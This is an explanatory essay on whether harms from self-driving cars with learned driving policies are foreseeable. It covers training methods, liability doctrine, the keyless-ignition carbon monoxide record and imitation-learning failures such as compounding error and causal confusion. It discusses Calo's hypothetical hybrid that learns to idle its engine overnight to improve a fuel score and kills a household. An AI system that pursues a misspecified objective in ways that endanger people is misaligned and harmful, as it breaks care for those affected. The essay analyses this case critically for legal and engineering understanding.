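# Foreseeability of harms from self-driving cars that learn from real-world data

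## What does it mean to foresee a harm, and how do cars learn to drive?

In a self-driving car, software steers, brakes and accelerates in place of a human driver. In most current systems, engineers trained the driving behaviour on recordings of people driving and on practice in simulation, rather than writing it line by line. This training produces a driving policy, a function that turns what the car perceives into what it does. Waymo's robotaxis have driven more than 200 million miles with no human at the wheel, according to the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Tesla's customers have driven more than 6.5 billion miles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) switched on, according to *Article 39*, Tesla's safety dossier for European regulators. The Tesla system steers and brakes, but a person in the driver's seat must watch the road and be ready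 to take over.

Self-driving cars will injure some people, sometimes in ways their developers did not expect. A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position would have anticipated it. A harm that surprised the developer may still have been foreseeable, because a more careful developer might have anticipated it. Whether a harm was foreseeable depends largely on how the car's driving policy came to behave as it does and on how specifically one describes the harm.

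### From sensors to steering

*Software Updates for Large-Scale Autonomous Vehicles Deployment* (Bhattacharjee and Shi, 2025) describes the traditional design, which divides driving into stages. Perception software uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) to detect what is around the car. Prediction models estimate what nearby people and vehicles will do next. Planning software picks a trajectory (a path and a speed), and control software turns it into movements of the steering, brakes and accelerator.

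In the early years, each stage used many small programs. Waymo had one model to detect pedestrians, another to track cars and another to tell when a light turned green. The company now calls that arrangement "modular spaghetti" and has moved to a few large models, so that data rather than engineers' assumptions determine what matters in a scene. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi have gone further by building "end-to-end" networks, which turn raw sensor data into steering commands. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, argues that such a network can learn subtle value judgments from real driving, according to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. But a pure end-to-end network need not produce any list of objects or predictions along the way, so an engineer investigating a crash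 may have nothing to inspect between the camera image and the steering command.

Waymo's own design sits between the two. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, and a slower vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, for rare scenes such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. Both feed a decoder that predicts other road users' behaviour and generates the car's trajectories. The components exchange learned numerical codes that people cannot readily interpret, but they also produce explicit descriptions of objects and road layouts that other software can check. The full-size models are too large to run in a vehicle, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their behaviour and installs those.

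Perception, prediction and the choice of trajectory are therefore largely learned, and the rules people still write by hand are mostly limits. Waymo uses a separate validation layer to check every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic law, although it describes this layer as AI-based too. Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, writes invariants such as "don't depart the roadway" and has its system learn driving style from expert humans. In the new Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA's end-to-end system does the core driving while a classical safety system runs in parallel. Aurora expects that any self-driving system sold as "end-to-end" will turn out not to be end-to-end in practice.

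Hand-written limits leave a lot open. A traffic code does not tell a driver how quickly to slow down after another car cuts in, which is Aurora's own example. Nor does a rule against leaving the road pick out one trajectory from the thousands that stay on it. Training fills that space, and most of what passengers and pedestrians experience as the car's driving lies inside it. (All of this comes from companies describing their own products. Axios pointed out that the safety standards Waymo recommends also favour the firm with the longest record.)

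### Copying and scoring

Developers train policies in two main ways, often one after the other. Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded human driving. The training software feeds the network a recorded moment, compares the network's output with what the human driver did, and adjusts the network's internal numbers to shrink the difference. It repeats this over an enormous collection of clips. Tesla describes the core of its system this way in a regulatory filing, and lists collision avoidance, safe following distances and respect for traffic signals among the "natural emergent properties" of the learning. Emergent behaviour is behaviour that no one specified and that arises from training or from interaction with surroundings. Tesla argues that its system therefore does not fit "rules-based, deterministic regulations" and needs exemptions from them. Unsafe following distances can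 also emerge from training without anyone specifying them.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, which is computed by a formula called the reward function. A simple reward function might give one point for each metre of progress, subtract ten for harsh braking and subtract a hundred thousand for a collision. The policy tries out actions, the formula scores them, and training makes the high-scoring actions more likely. Because a half-trained policy would be dangerous on public streets, the trials take place in simulation, where Waymo (2026) reports that its software drives billions of miles. According to Tesla's release notes for version 14.3 of its system, reproduced in Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14.3 rolls out with MLIR rewrite, 20% faster reactions*, Tesla improved the car's handling of small animals by training on harder examples and "adding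 rewards for better proactive safety". Engineers chose the rewards but did not program the braking or the change of path that earned them.

Each method can go wrong in its own way, since recordings have gaps and a formula can omit something its author cared about. But developers do directly choose where the policy may drive. The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which a system is designed to work. According to FreightWaves' *Aurora unveils safety blueprint ahead of driverless truck debut*, Aurora kept its first driverless trucks to highways in Arizona, New Mexico and Texas with speed limits from 25 to 75 mph. The automated valet parking covered by the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) has a much narrower domain, parking areas at no more than 30 km/h. In a narrower domain, a developer has fewer situations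 to anticipate, and a missed one is likely to do less damage.

### Frozen policies and policies that keep learning

Much legal writing about AI assumes that the machine keeps learning after it is sold. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*, compares new AI software to a child's brain, which is then shaped by experience, and infers that developers lose control of the software once a customer has it. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (2022), by Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, also lists continuous learning among the features that make it hard to trace the cause of harm from AI.

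Today, developers normally train a driving policy, freeze it, test it and release it as a numbered version, which stays the same until the next version replaces it. The fleet's experience shapes later versions only through the developer. At Waymo, software flags poor driving from the road, the company generates better alternatives as training data, and the retrained policy goes through simulation and a safety review before any car receives it. Bhattacharjee and Shi recommend shipping an end-to-end model as a single signed package, running it first in "shadow mode" (it computes decisions but does not control the car), then turning it on in a small group of vehicles, with the old version ready to be restored instantly. NVIDIA's automotive chief, Ali Kani, speaks of turning every car into "a living, learning machine", but that learning arrives through data and software updates.

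Standards writers and regulators treat learning on the road as a separate matter. According to Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for AI in road vehicles, calls such learning an "online method" and leaves room for other requirements to govern it. Their paper, *What's Really Different with AI?*, also sets it aside as "a whole additional category of challenges". According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle rules, a draft UN resolution from 2023 recommends that updates to AI software should not significantly change certified functions without recertification.

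This matters for foreseeability because the policy that injures someone is normally one that the developer could test for as long as it liked before deciding to release it. The developer cannot argue that the customer's use changed the policy. Engineers can also keep a copy and run it again on the sensor data from a crash.

A frozen policy can still behave in ways its developers did not expect. Nolte and colleagues give two separate reasons. The first is the open world, in which no developer can list every situation a car will meet, even if the car runs entirely on hand-written rules. The second applies only to learned systems, whose networks have up to trillions of interacting parameters. Nobody can predict a network's behaviour by inspecting those parameters, and a slight change in the input can produce a large change in the output. Updates can also change the car's behaviour unexpectedly.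 In an example from Bhattacharjee and Shi, a new version of the network that classifies pedestrians alters the timing of messages to the planning software, which causes the car to take a different path.

### Four ways to describe the same harm

Suppose a self-driving car hits a pedestrian who is crossing the street away from a crosswalk. Whether the developer could have foreseen the collision depends on how specifically it is described. The table shows four useful levels of description, with invented details.

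| Level | The harm, described at that level | Where advance knowledge could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | The car hits a pedestrian | Ordinary knowledge of traffic |
| Rate | The fleet hits a pedestrian away from a crosswalk about once in 20 million miles | Crash and mileage records, simulation |
| Situation | At dusk, a person steps out from behind a delivery van in the middle of a block | Scenario tests, reports of near misses |
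| Mechanism | People in the training clips stepped out mostly at painted crosswalks, so the network gave this person a low probability of doing so and the car braked late | Analysis of the network and its data, often only after the crash |

The kind of harm is easy to foresee. People cross in the middle of the block every day, and anyone who puts a car on a city street knows that it could hit one of them. The rate of such collisions has to be measured. At one per 20 million miles, a fleet that drives 200 million miles would have ten on average. If the collisions are independent of one another, the chance of having none is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. The developer can then be almost certain that its cars will hit someone, without knowing who, where or why.

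Situations are harder to foresee because there are so many of them. Waymo concedes that finding every edge case on the road is impossible, and Aurora wrote in a safety report that it "cannot possibly test every situation". The delivery van at dusk may or may not turn up in simulation. The mechanism is even harder to foresee, for the reasons Nolte and colleagues give.

People can know something at one level without knowing it at the next, and they can learn about the levels in any order. A test engineer may discover that the car brakes late for people who step out from behind vans, but not know why. A researcher may show that a network relies on crosswalk paint and still be unable to tell how often that will matter on real streets.

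A developer can also respond differently at each level. If it knows only the kind of harm, it can fit an independent emergency brake and slow the car beside parked vehicles. If it can estimate the rate, it can compare the policy with human drivers and hold back a release that does worse. If it knows the situation, it can add similar scenes to the training data or keep the car off streets where it arises. If it knows the mechanism, it can aim a repair at the cause. A developer that didn't foresee the mechanism may therefore still have had several ways to prevent the crash, so "nobody could have predicted what the network did" is a weaker defence than it sounds.

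In a dispute, each side has a reason to describe the harm at the level of detail that helps its case. The injured person's lawyer will say that a car hit a pedestrian, while the developer's lawyer will talk about the dusk, the van and an obscure statistical pattern in a neural network. Both descriptions are true, but American courts have tended towards the broader one. In *Derdiarian v. Felix*, which the *Texas Law Review* note discusses, the court held that the "precise manner of the event need not be anticipated".

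How much the choice matters depends on the kind of legal claim, and Fernández Llorca and colleagues distinguish three. In negligence, the injured person must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. In product liability, the injured person must show that a defect in the product caused the harm, whether or not anyone was careless. Under strict liability in the narrower sense, whoever carries on a risky activity pays when the risk results in harm, however careful they were. Foreseeability is central to negligence and matters least under strict liability. It can enter product liability through the test for a defect, as when an American court asks whether another design would have reduced foreseeable risks.

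## Could a learning car cause a kind of harm that nobody could foresee?

A developer usually knows what kinds of harm its cars can cause, even when it can't predict where or how a particular harm will happen. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks that machines which find their own ways to reach a goal could cause kinds of harm their developers can't foresee. If he is right, a car could kill people in a way so unexpected that courts applying the ordinary rules would hold nobody liable.

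### The hybrid in the garage

Calo gave his example in a 2018 column for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. In it, a manufacturer sells a self-driving hybrid, with a petrol engine and a battery. The designers give the car the goal of using less fuel and let it experiment with its own systems, as long as it follows traffic rules and meets passengers' expectations. About a month after deployment, one car's software learns that the car is more efficient overall when it starts the day with a full battery. The car therefore runs its engine overnight in the garage, and carbon monoxide from the exhaust kills everyone in the house. In another version, from Stanford CIS's *Self-Driving Cars, Thinking Machines Will Test Limits Of Tort Law*, the owners forgot to plug the car in that night.

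The example assumes a badly written objective, such as a formula that counts only the fuel used on trips, because idling an engine to charge a battery also burns fuel. It also assumes that the car keeps learning after it is sold, which developers do not normally allow today. But a frozen policy could have learned the same behavior earlier in simulation, and a simulator that tracked fuel but not the air in the garage would not reveal the danger.

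Calo concedes that crashes are easy for the law, because a product that is supposed to move people safely has plainly failed when it crashes, and judges will make whoever built it pay. The designers of the hybrid, however, tell the court that they expected crashes and empty fuel tanks but never poisoning. Calo argues that even under strict liability, the family must show that the defendant could foresee at least the category of harm. Courts impose this requirement through proximate cause, the legal limit on which consequences of an act a defendant must pay for. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) gives the same account of strict liability in common-law countries. If nobody could have foreseen poisoning, the family's claim fails, and the result is what Calo calls "victims without perpetrators".

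Calo (2015) wrote in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* that emergent behaviour may bring about a "lesser or altered role for foreseeability" in tort law, the body of law that compensates people for injuries. He expected courts to borrow from environmental and financial regulation, where officials set rules that keep an uncertain risk at a tolerable level. By 2018 he thought that courts might have to give up foreseeability as a limit on liability. He didn't want designers to give up adaptive machines, but he asked them to test more in simulation, to let outside researchers probe deployed systems without fear of a lawsuit, and to have a machine check with a person before it acts on an unexpected solution. He thought the law could handle the first generation of mainstream self-driving cars, but he worried about the next generation.

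### What the mink case decided

Calo contrasts two accidents to show that strict liability has this limit. A company that demolishes a building with explosives must pay if the vibrations bring down a nearby parking garage, even if it followed the best practices in the trade. It need not pay if the vibrations cause mink on a nearby farm to eat their young. Calo attributes the difference to foreseeability. The mink example comes from *Foster v. Preston Mill Co*, a Washington Supreme Court decision, but the opinion by Hamley (1954) rests on something other than foreseeability.

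Preston Mill was blasting a logging road about two and a quarter miles from B. W. Foster's mink ranch. It was May, when mink give birth, and the frightened mothers ran back and forth in their cages and killed their kittens. After the ranch had lost 35 or 40 kittens, its manager told the company that the blasting was causing the deaths. The company cut its normal charge from 19 or 20 sticks of explosive to 14 but kept blasting, because pausing for several weeks would have delayed its logging until another season. Foster sued only over the kittens that died after the manager's warning, and the trial court awarded him $1,953.68.

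Although the company therefore knew what its blasts were doing, the Washington Supreme Court reversed the award. It asked whether the harm came from one of the risks that make blasting "ultrahazardous", meaning dangerous enough to bring strict liability. Flying rock and shock waves are among those risks. The court held that mink killing their young after a distant, fairly mild blast is not, and it blamed the "exceedingly nervous disposition of mink" and Foster's unusual use of his land. It left open a claim on other grounds, including breach of a state law that required notice of some blasting within 1,500 feet of a fur farm, a danger legislators had evidently already considered.

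The opinion does touch on foresight. The court quoted a rule from the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, that protects those whom the blaster "should recognize as likely to be harmed". The company won, but not because the harm surprised it.

The outcome for the hybrid is less certain under the court's actual test than under Calo's version. If a court made carmakers strictly liable because cars hit people, the rule might not cover poisoning, and the family could lose even if the industry understood the danger well. If the court did so because learned systems act in ways their makers can't predict, the rule would cover an unpredicted engine start. Exhaust is also a hazard of the car itself, which makes it more like flying rock than like a nervous animal.

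### Karnow's wider claim

Calo thinks that some harms will not be foreseen. Curtis Karnow, a California judge, goes further in *The application of traditional tort theory to embodied machine intelligence* (2013), where he suggests that companies that sell or use truly autonomous robots are unlikely to be liable under either negligence or strict liability. As Erdélyi and Erdélyi summarise his reasoning, both doctrines depend on foreseeability. A complex robot and its complex surroundings affect each other in non-linear ways, so a small change in one can produce a large change in the other. The robot's acts and the harms they cause are therefore not foreseeable in the sense the law requires. Karnow limits the claim to robots that meet his own definition of autonomous, and he says that existing drones do not.

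The argument is incomplete, because a harm can be foreseeable even when the act that causes it isn't. Anyone can predict that a delivery robot moving through a crowd may trip somebody, even though its exact path over the next minute is unpredictable. Non-linear interaction explains why the path is unpredictable, but it doesn't show that the kinds of injury are too. American courts have tended to describe the harm in fairly general terms when deciding whether it was foreseeable.

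Harry Surden and Mary-Anne Williams's *Technological Opacity, Predictability, and Self-Driving Cars* (2016) examines what pedestrians and other people near a self-driving car can predict. People on a street avoid many collisions by guessing what others have noticed and intend to do, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. This works less well on a self-driving car, so its movements may be harder to anticipate than a human driver's. Surden and Williams want the law to encourage designs that make these cars easier to predict. Their argument does not help a developer who claims that a collision was unforeseeable, because a developer who knows that pedestrians will misread its cars has reason to expect collisions as a result.

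### Carbon monoxide before Calo's example

Calo's designers say they never imagined a danger from carbon monoxide, but carmakers and their regulator had been dealing with it for years, mainly because of keyless ignition. A driver with an ordinary key stops the engine by turning and removing it, while the driver of a keyless car presses a button and can walk away with the fob while the engine is still running. If the car is in an attached garage, exhaust can fill the house.

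In 2002 the general counsel of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration warned carmakers that keyless ignitions would lead to mishaps through human error, according to The New York Times' *Deadly Convenience*. In 2006 a 70-year-old woman in Florida died after she left her keyless Toyota Avalon running in the garage.

Five years later, in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Theft Protection and Rollaway Prevention* (2011), NHTSA described the danger of a car left running in an enclosed space, "such as a garage adjoining a home". It proposed a rule requiring an alarm outside the car that would sound when the driver got out with the engine or motor still on, and it considered an automatic shut-off for stationary vehicles. Annual production of keyless cars had risen from about 5,000 in model year 2002 to more than 1.2 million in model year 2008. The agency estimated that the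 changes would cost so little that the rule would pay for itself if it prevented one serious injury in three years.

NHTSA had to rely on complaints from owners for this proposal because its main databases record crashes in traffic and omit cases in which a parked car poisons a family. A developer who drew its list of possible harms from crash statistics would therefore have missed this one. That makes the surprise of Calo's designers a little easier to believe, although they could have learned of the harm from the proposal.

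The industry opposed the rule, and NHTSA had not put it into force by 2018, when the Utah broadcaster KSL reported on the delay. A 2015 class action cited 13 deaths. Seven came after the 2011 proposal, according to Consumerist's *Proposed Keyless Ignition Alert Rule May Have Prevented Carbon Monoxide Deaths* (2015). Courthouse News reported that the lead plaintiff had twice left his hybrid, a 2011 Toyota Prius, on by mistake, once in his garage, because he could not hear the engine. A judge dismissed the suit in 2016, so a documented hazard did not guarantee compensation. By May 2018 the *Times* had counted 28 deaths since 2006, according to Fortune (2018). The true number is unknown because no federal agency keeps full records, as The New York Times noted.

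The Chevrolet Volt comes closest to Calo's hybrid, because it could start its own engine in a garage. The Volt is a plug-in hybrid that switches to petrol when its battery runs low. In a 2015 defect report to NHTSA, General Motors described the risk of a driver getting out of a 2011, 2012 or 2013 Volt and leaving it on. The battery would drain, the petrol engine "will automatically start itself" to recharge it (recall summary, Justia's *CHEVROLET VOLT 2012* page), and carbon monoxide could build up in an enclosed garage. The recall covered about 64,000 cars, and the company knew of two injuries and no deaths, according to Associated Press' *GM recalls Volts; new software fixes carbon monoxide trouble* (2015). Green Car Reports, a trade site, had written about the Volt's keyless system and the risk of leaving the car on in a garage more than two years earlier. General Motors had dealers install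 software that limits how long an idle car can stay on.

All this happened three years before Calo's column. Poisoning by exhaust was a familiar harm, and a hybrid's engine starting in a garage with nobody at the wheel was a familiar situation. Part of the mechanism also had a precedent, since the Volt's engine started in order to charge the battery. Calo's story added a new reason for the engine to start. His car had learned that a full battery in the morning improved its score, while the Volt was following a programmed response to a low battery after a driver's mistake.

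A careful designer did not need to foresee that reason. A limit on how long the engine may run in a parked car would have saved the family whether the engine started because of a forgetful driver, a programmed rule or a learned habit. The people in the house die of the same thing in each case. Calo's defenders could say that the industry's known problem was forgetfulness, and that a car that starts its own engine and poisons people is a different category, but the difference is only in how the harm comes about. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article in the *Journal of Tort Law*, argues more generally that calling a harm unforeseeable because it came about in a new way misallocates responsibility.

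### Looking for a truly new kind of harm

Calo describes several real cases of software that surprised its makers. A Twitter bot threatened a fashion show in Amsterdam, and the organisers called the police. In the "flash crash" of 2010, high-speed trading programs helped to cut the Dow Jones share index by about 10 per cent within minutes. In his 2015 article, he adds that competing pricing programs on Amazon raised the price of a book to $23.6 million. These kinds of harm were already familiar, because people had made threats, panicked markets and set absurd prices long before software did. The trading and pricing cases do support Calo's narrower point that surprises are especially likely when several such systems react to one another.

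Unforeseeable harms are even harder to find for cars, because the hardware limits what the software can do. A car can move its own weight, burn fuel, discharge a battery, emit light and sound, and lock people in. Engineers have long known how each of these can injure someone. Suppose a driving policy learned that flickering the headlights made pedestrians clear the road faster, and the flicker gave one of them a seizure. Doctors already know that flashing light can trigger seizures, so this harm was foreseeable even if it surprised the people who trained the policy. If a new type of lidar laser damaged the body in a way that medicine had not yet discovered, that harm would be unforeseeable, but a car that ran entirely on hand-written rules would cause it too.

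Calo's worry is strongest in the headlight example. Somebody knows about almost every way of hurting a person, but a court can't expect a team of driving engineers to know all of it. Foreseeability depends on what a reasonable developer would have foreseen, so it matters how closely the knowledge was related to the developer's own work. The harm from exhaust in garages was foreseeable, because the car industry itself had dealt with recalls and proposed rules about it. Seizures from flickering light are less closely related to a developer's work, though a company that designs headlights could still find out about them. A learning system that searches through unusual combinations of actions may turn up such remote hazards more often than a human engineer would. A reasonable developer might not have found some of them, though these cases are probably rare.

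The answer also depends on how broadly the category of harm is defined. If the category is bodily injury, every injury a car causes is foreseeable, and the foreseeability requirement excludes nothing. But nearly every harm is new if categories are as narrow as poisoning by an engine that started itself to improve an efficiency score. Calo's conclusion depends on how broad the categories are, but he never says how to decide that.

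### Who controls the risk?

Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, replied to Calo's article within months in *The Path of Robotics Law* (Balkin, 2015). He accepts that emergent behaviour will strain the law, but denies that it is an "essential quality" of robots from which legal consequences follow. In his view, lawyers care about it only because existing law has no easy answer to who should pay. He also separates whether an injury will happen from how and when it will happen, which Calo's example treats together. Some injury is foreseeable whenever anyone introduces a new technology, but how and when it happens may be much less foreseeable to each of the many people a victim might sue, such as the owner, the retailer, the hardware designer or a programmer. This places the difficulty mostly in the details and the number of people involved, and much less in the kind of harm.

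Balkin also expects people to play down emergence when a machine produces something valuable that they want to own, and to play it up when the machine hurts someone. A company that has taken credit for good emergent behavior, as Tesla has in its regulatory filing, would find it awkward to disclaim responsibility for bad behavior by arguing that nobody programmed it.

A more basic objection is that words such as "autonomous" and "unpredictable" misdescribe the technology. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, argues that AI systems do not cause harm by themselves. People choose the data, the objective and the training method, and harm that occurs through the system results from those choices. She writes that human control is spread across many people but has not vanished. If courts and lawmakers believe it has, they will underestimate how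 much harm people could have prevented, and they may fail to connect an injury to the conduct that led to it.

She argues in part that present systems are deterministic, meaning they give the same output for the same input if all the relevant conditions are the same. Determinism helps an investigator after a crash, but a deterministic program can still surprise the person who wrote it. Her complaint about human-like language also applies more to Karnow's "autonomous" robots than to Calo, who chose the word "emergence" to avoid suggesting that robots have intentions.

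Kim's stronger point is that a trained system cannot set aside the mathematical objective it was given. The designers of Calo's hybrid wrote the goal it pursued, allowed it to start the engine while parked, and set no limit on how long the engine could run. Identifiable people at one company made those decisions. To decide whether they were careless, a court would ask what a reasonable designer of hybrids knew about exhaust in garages, and the Volt recall would be an obvious piece of evidence.

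## How does training on recorded driving produce failures nobody programmed?

Calo's hybrid poisoned a family because its designers wrote a bad objective. In imitation learning, the objective is to match what human drivers did. Nearly all of those drivers drove safely, but the resulting policy can still crash in ways that none of them did. One reason is that small mistakes build on one another. The policy can also learn to respond to the wrong cue, or people may treat the car differently from how they treated the recorded drivers.

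### Small mistakes that build on one another

If a policy steers slightly too far left on a straight road, it puts the car in a position that the training data barely cover, because the recorded drivers mostly kept to the middle of the lane. Its next output is therefore less reliable and may take the car further left, where examples are scarcer still. Engineers call a difference between the situations in the training data and those the car meets "distribution shift". Here the policy's own driving causes the shift, so the policy can fail even on an ordinary road.

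Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Divide a drive into T decisions and let each one cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let ε be the chance that the policy departs from an expert driver's choice, measured in situations that the expert would have reached. Then:

expected cost of the policy ≤ expected cost of the expert + εT²

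The policy has at most a chance ε of making its first mistake at each of the T decisions. After that mistake, it can get all the remaining decisions wrong, of which there are at most T. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most T × ε × T, or εT².

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, or ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, the policy would make an average of εT = 0.1 bad decisions per drive if a slip did no further harm. That is one every ten drives. The bound allows εT² = 10 per drive, a hundred times as many, and doubling the length of the drive quadruples it. Real policies may do much better than this bound, but some problems come close to it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a simple prediction task whose formula gives about 4.7 mistakes with the same numbers. Roughly one run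 in ten contains a slip, and on average half the run is still to come.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Developers first train the policy on expert driving, then let it drive, record the situations it gets into, and ask the expert what to do in each one. They add the answers to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat. If ε now means the error rate in the situations the policy gets into, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong decision can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1, the extra cost in the example is back to 0.1.

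But u stays small only if the expert could recover within a few steps. A driver can easily correct a drift in an empty lane but may not have time to correct a drift towards a lorry. At worst, u grows with T, and the bound is no better than before.

The 2010 results are less reassuring for steering because they assume that a learner can match the expert's choice exactly most of the time, which is realistic for chess moves but not for steering angles. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that with continuous actions a policy's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where disturbances die away on their own. The proof covers policies that respond smoothly to their inputs and involve little or no randomness. It relies on a specially built hard case, so it doesn't predict that real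 cars will behave this badly.

Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways to avoid the problem, such as committing to several actions at a time or collecting demonstrations from a wider range of situations. Waymo's researchers suspect that the model in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) benefits from picking each movement from a finite list, which may hide some of the small errors.

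### Failing an ordinary turn

Whether current models show compounding error depends on the test. In an open-loop test, the model proposes a plan for a recorded moment, and the tester scores the plan without moving the car. In a closed-loop test, a simulator carries out the plan and gives the model the resulting view, so an early mistake affects everything after it.

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores on recorded situations with their driving in simulation, using ordinary turns at junctions. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores plans made from recorded situations, four leading models turned correctly in 86 to 95 per cent of cases. Six leading models, including those four, then drove through 269 turns in three photorealistic simulators. They passed 36 per cent on average, and the best result for any model in any simulator was 68 per cent. Replays of the human drivers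 passed 88 to 100 per cent. Traffic seldom caused the models' failures. In nine of ten failed turns, the car ran off the road, stalled or missed the turn without hitting another vehicle.

To find the cause, Gao and colleagues rotated each car by 4 degrees at the entrance to a junction, in the direction its model was sensitive to. The cars then failed between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise passed. Moving a car 5 centimetres sideways made almost no difference. The researchers also fixed about half of the failed turns they tested by correcting each plan for the car's heading error, which was typically less than 2 degrees.

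The lane-keeping model from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, passed 19 per cent of the turns in one simulator. More training on recordings raised this to 51 per cent, and training the model on its own mistakes, with a version of DAgger, raised it to 76 per cent. In the other two simulators, where the model never trained, its pass rate rose from 11 to 56 per cent and from 3 to 47 per cent.

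They then trained the model to recover from errors they introduced on purpose. It recovered from 23 of 27 such errors, against 14 for a comparison model trained for just as long, but it did no better on the turns it drove by itself. Training a policy to correct the errors its developer thought of may therefore not fix the errors it makes on its own.

### What the recordings leave out

Most driving is uneventful. The NVIDIA data used in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) was 91.8 per cent lane keeping, 5.2 per cent turns and 3 per cent lane changes. Near-collisions are rarer still, because competent drivers avoid them. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) compared the training data of SimLingo, a widely used driving model, with the model's own driving in simulation. SimLingo had few examples of near-collisions to learn from,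 but it came close to collisions far more often than the expert driver in its data. Collisions accounted for about 80 per cent of its failed routes.

Collecting more recordings does not necessarily solve this. Naumann and colleagues trained a simple camera-based network on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. Its predictions of the human driver's path kept improving with more data, but they estimated that reducing the error by another 5 per cent would take about 273,000 more hours. In closed-loop tests on two quiet highway routes, its driving stopped improving at 256 hours of training data, when the car was leaving the road about once a kilometre.

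Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo used 447,000 hours of driving and found that closed-loop performance in simulation also improved with scale. Their result shows that a plateau like NVIDIA's isn't inevitable, although their model had an easier task because it received road layouts and the positions of other road users instead of raw camera images. But better average performance doesn't show how a model handles rare situations. The Waymo researchers suggest that driving models need so much data partly because the less common kinds of driving are hard to capture.

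Choosing the right data can matter more than collecting a lot of it. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Zheng et al., 2026) found that adding rare scenarios worked better than adding random ones. But a developer must think of a rare scenario before deliberately adding it.

Closed-loop training can turn up situations nobody thought of, because the policy drives into them itself. Zhong and colleagues, some of whom work for Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, retrained SimLingo this way. They cut the share of moments within a tenth of a second of a collision by 45 per cent and raised the success rate on unfamiliar scenarios from 55 to 63 per cent. They also found that the expert software they used as a teacher did not always produce a plan that would prevent the crash, and u is large in these cases. Sometimes the software took over too late, and sometimes it only braked when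 it also needed to steer.

*Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) argues that human experts can't label enough situations by hand. Reinforcement learning avoids this labelling, but it depends on handcrafted rewards and on simulators that differ from real roads.

One small trial on a real car is a reason for caution about closed-loop training. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a driving model built on a foundation model, a large network that developers first train on broad data such as images and text. The original version completed one of five runs without the safety driver braking. After extra open-loop training it completed four, but after extra closed-loop training it completed only two. Five runs are too few to rank the methods, but they show that a gain in simulation may not carry over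 to the road.

### Copying the wrong cue

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever someone brakes. A network trained on video that includes the dashboard can predict the human driver's braking almost perfectly from the light. When the network drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so a network that waits for the light doesn't brake. A second network that receives the same video with the dashboard covered has to rely on seeing a pedestrian ahead, and it drives well. The first network's failure is an example of causal confusion, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the right action but doesn't cause it.

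"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" reports tests on two simple control tasks and three Atari games. For each task, the researchers trained two identical networks on the same demonstrations, but one also received the expert's previous action, for example as a small number in the corner of the screen. Both networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations held back from training. When they had to play, the network with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to match the other, or never matched it. In Pong, it scored worse even though its prediction error was lower.

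De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who had trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's past positions predicted the demonstrator's driving better than one that didn't, but when it drove, it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions. Testing a policy on recordings held back from training can therefore mislead a developer, because the false cue accompanies the right action in those recordings too.

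The proposed fix was to train one network that could ignore any combination of its inputs, then test different combinations to see which gave good results. This worked within tens of trial runs on the simple control tasks but had not yet been tried on realistic driving.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, studied a form of causal confusion they call the inertia problem. In recorded driving, a car that is stopped, for instance at a red light, is nearly always still stopped a moment later. A policy that receives the car's speed can therefore learn to keep a stopped car stopped.

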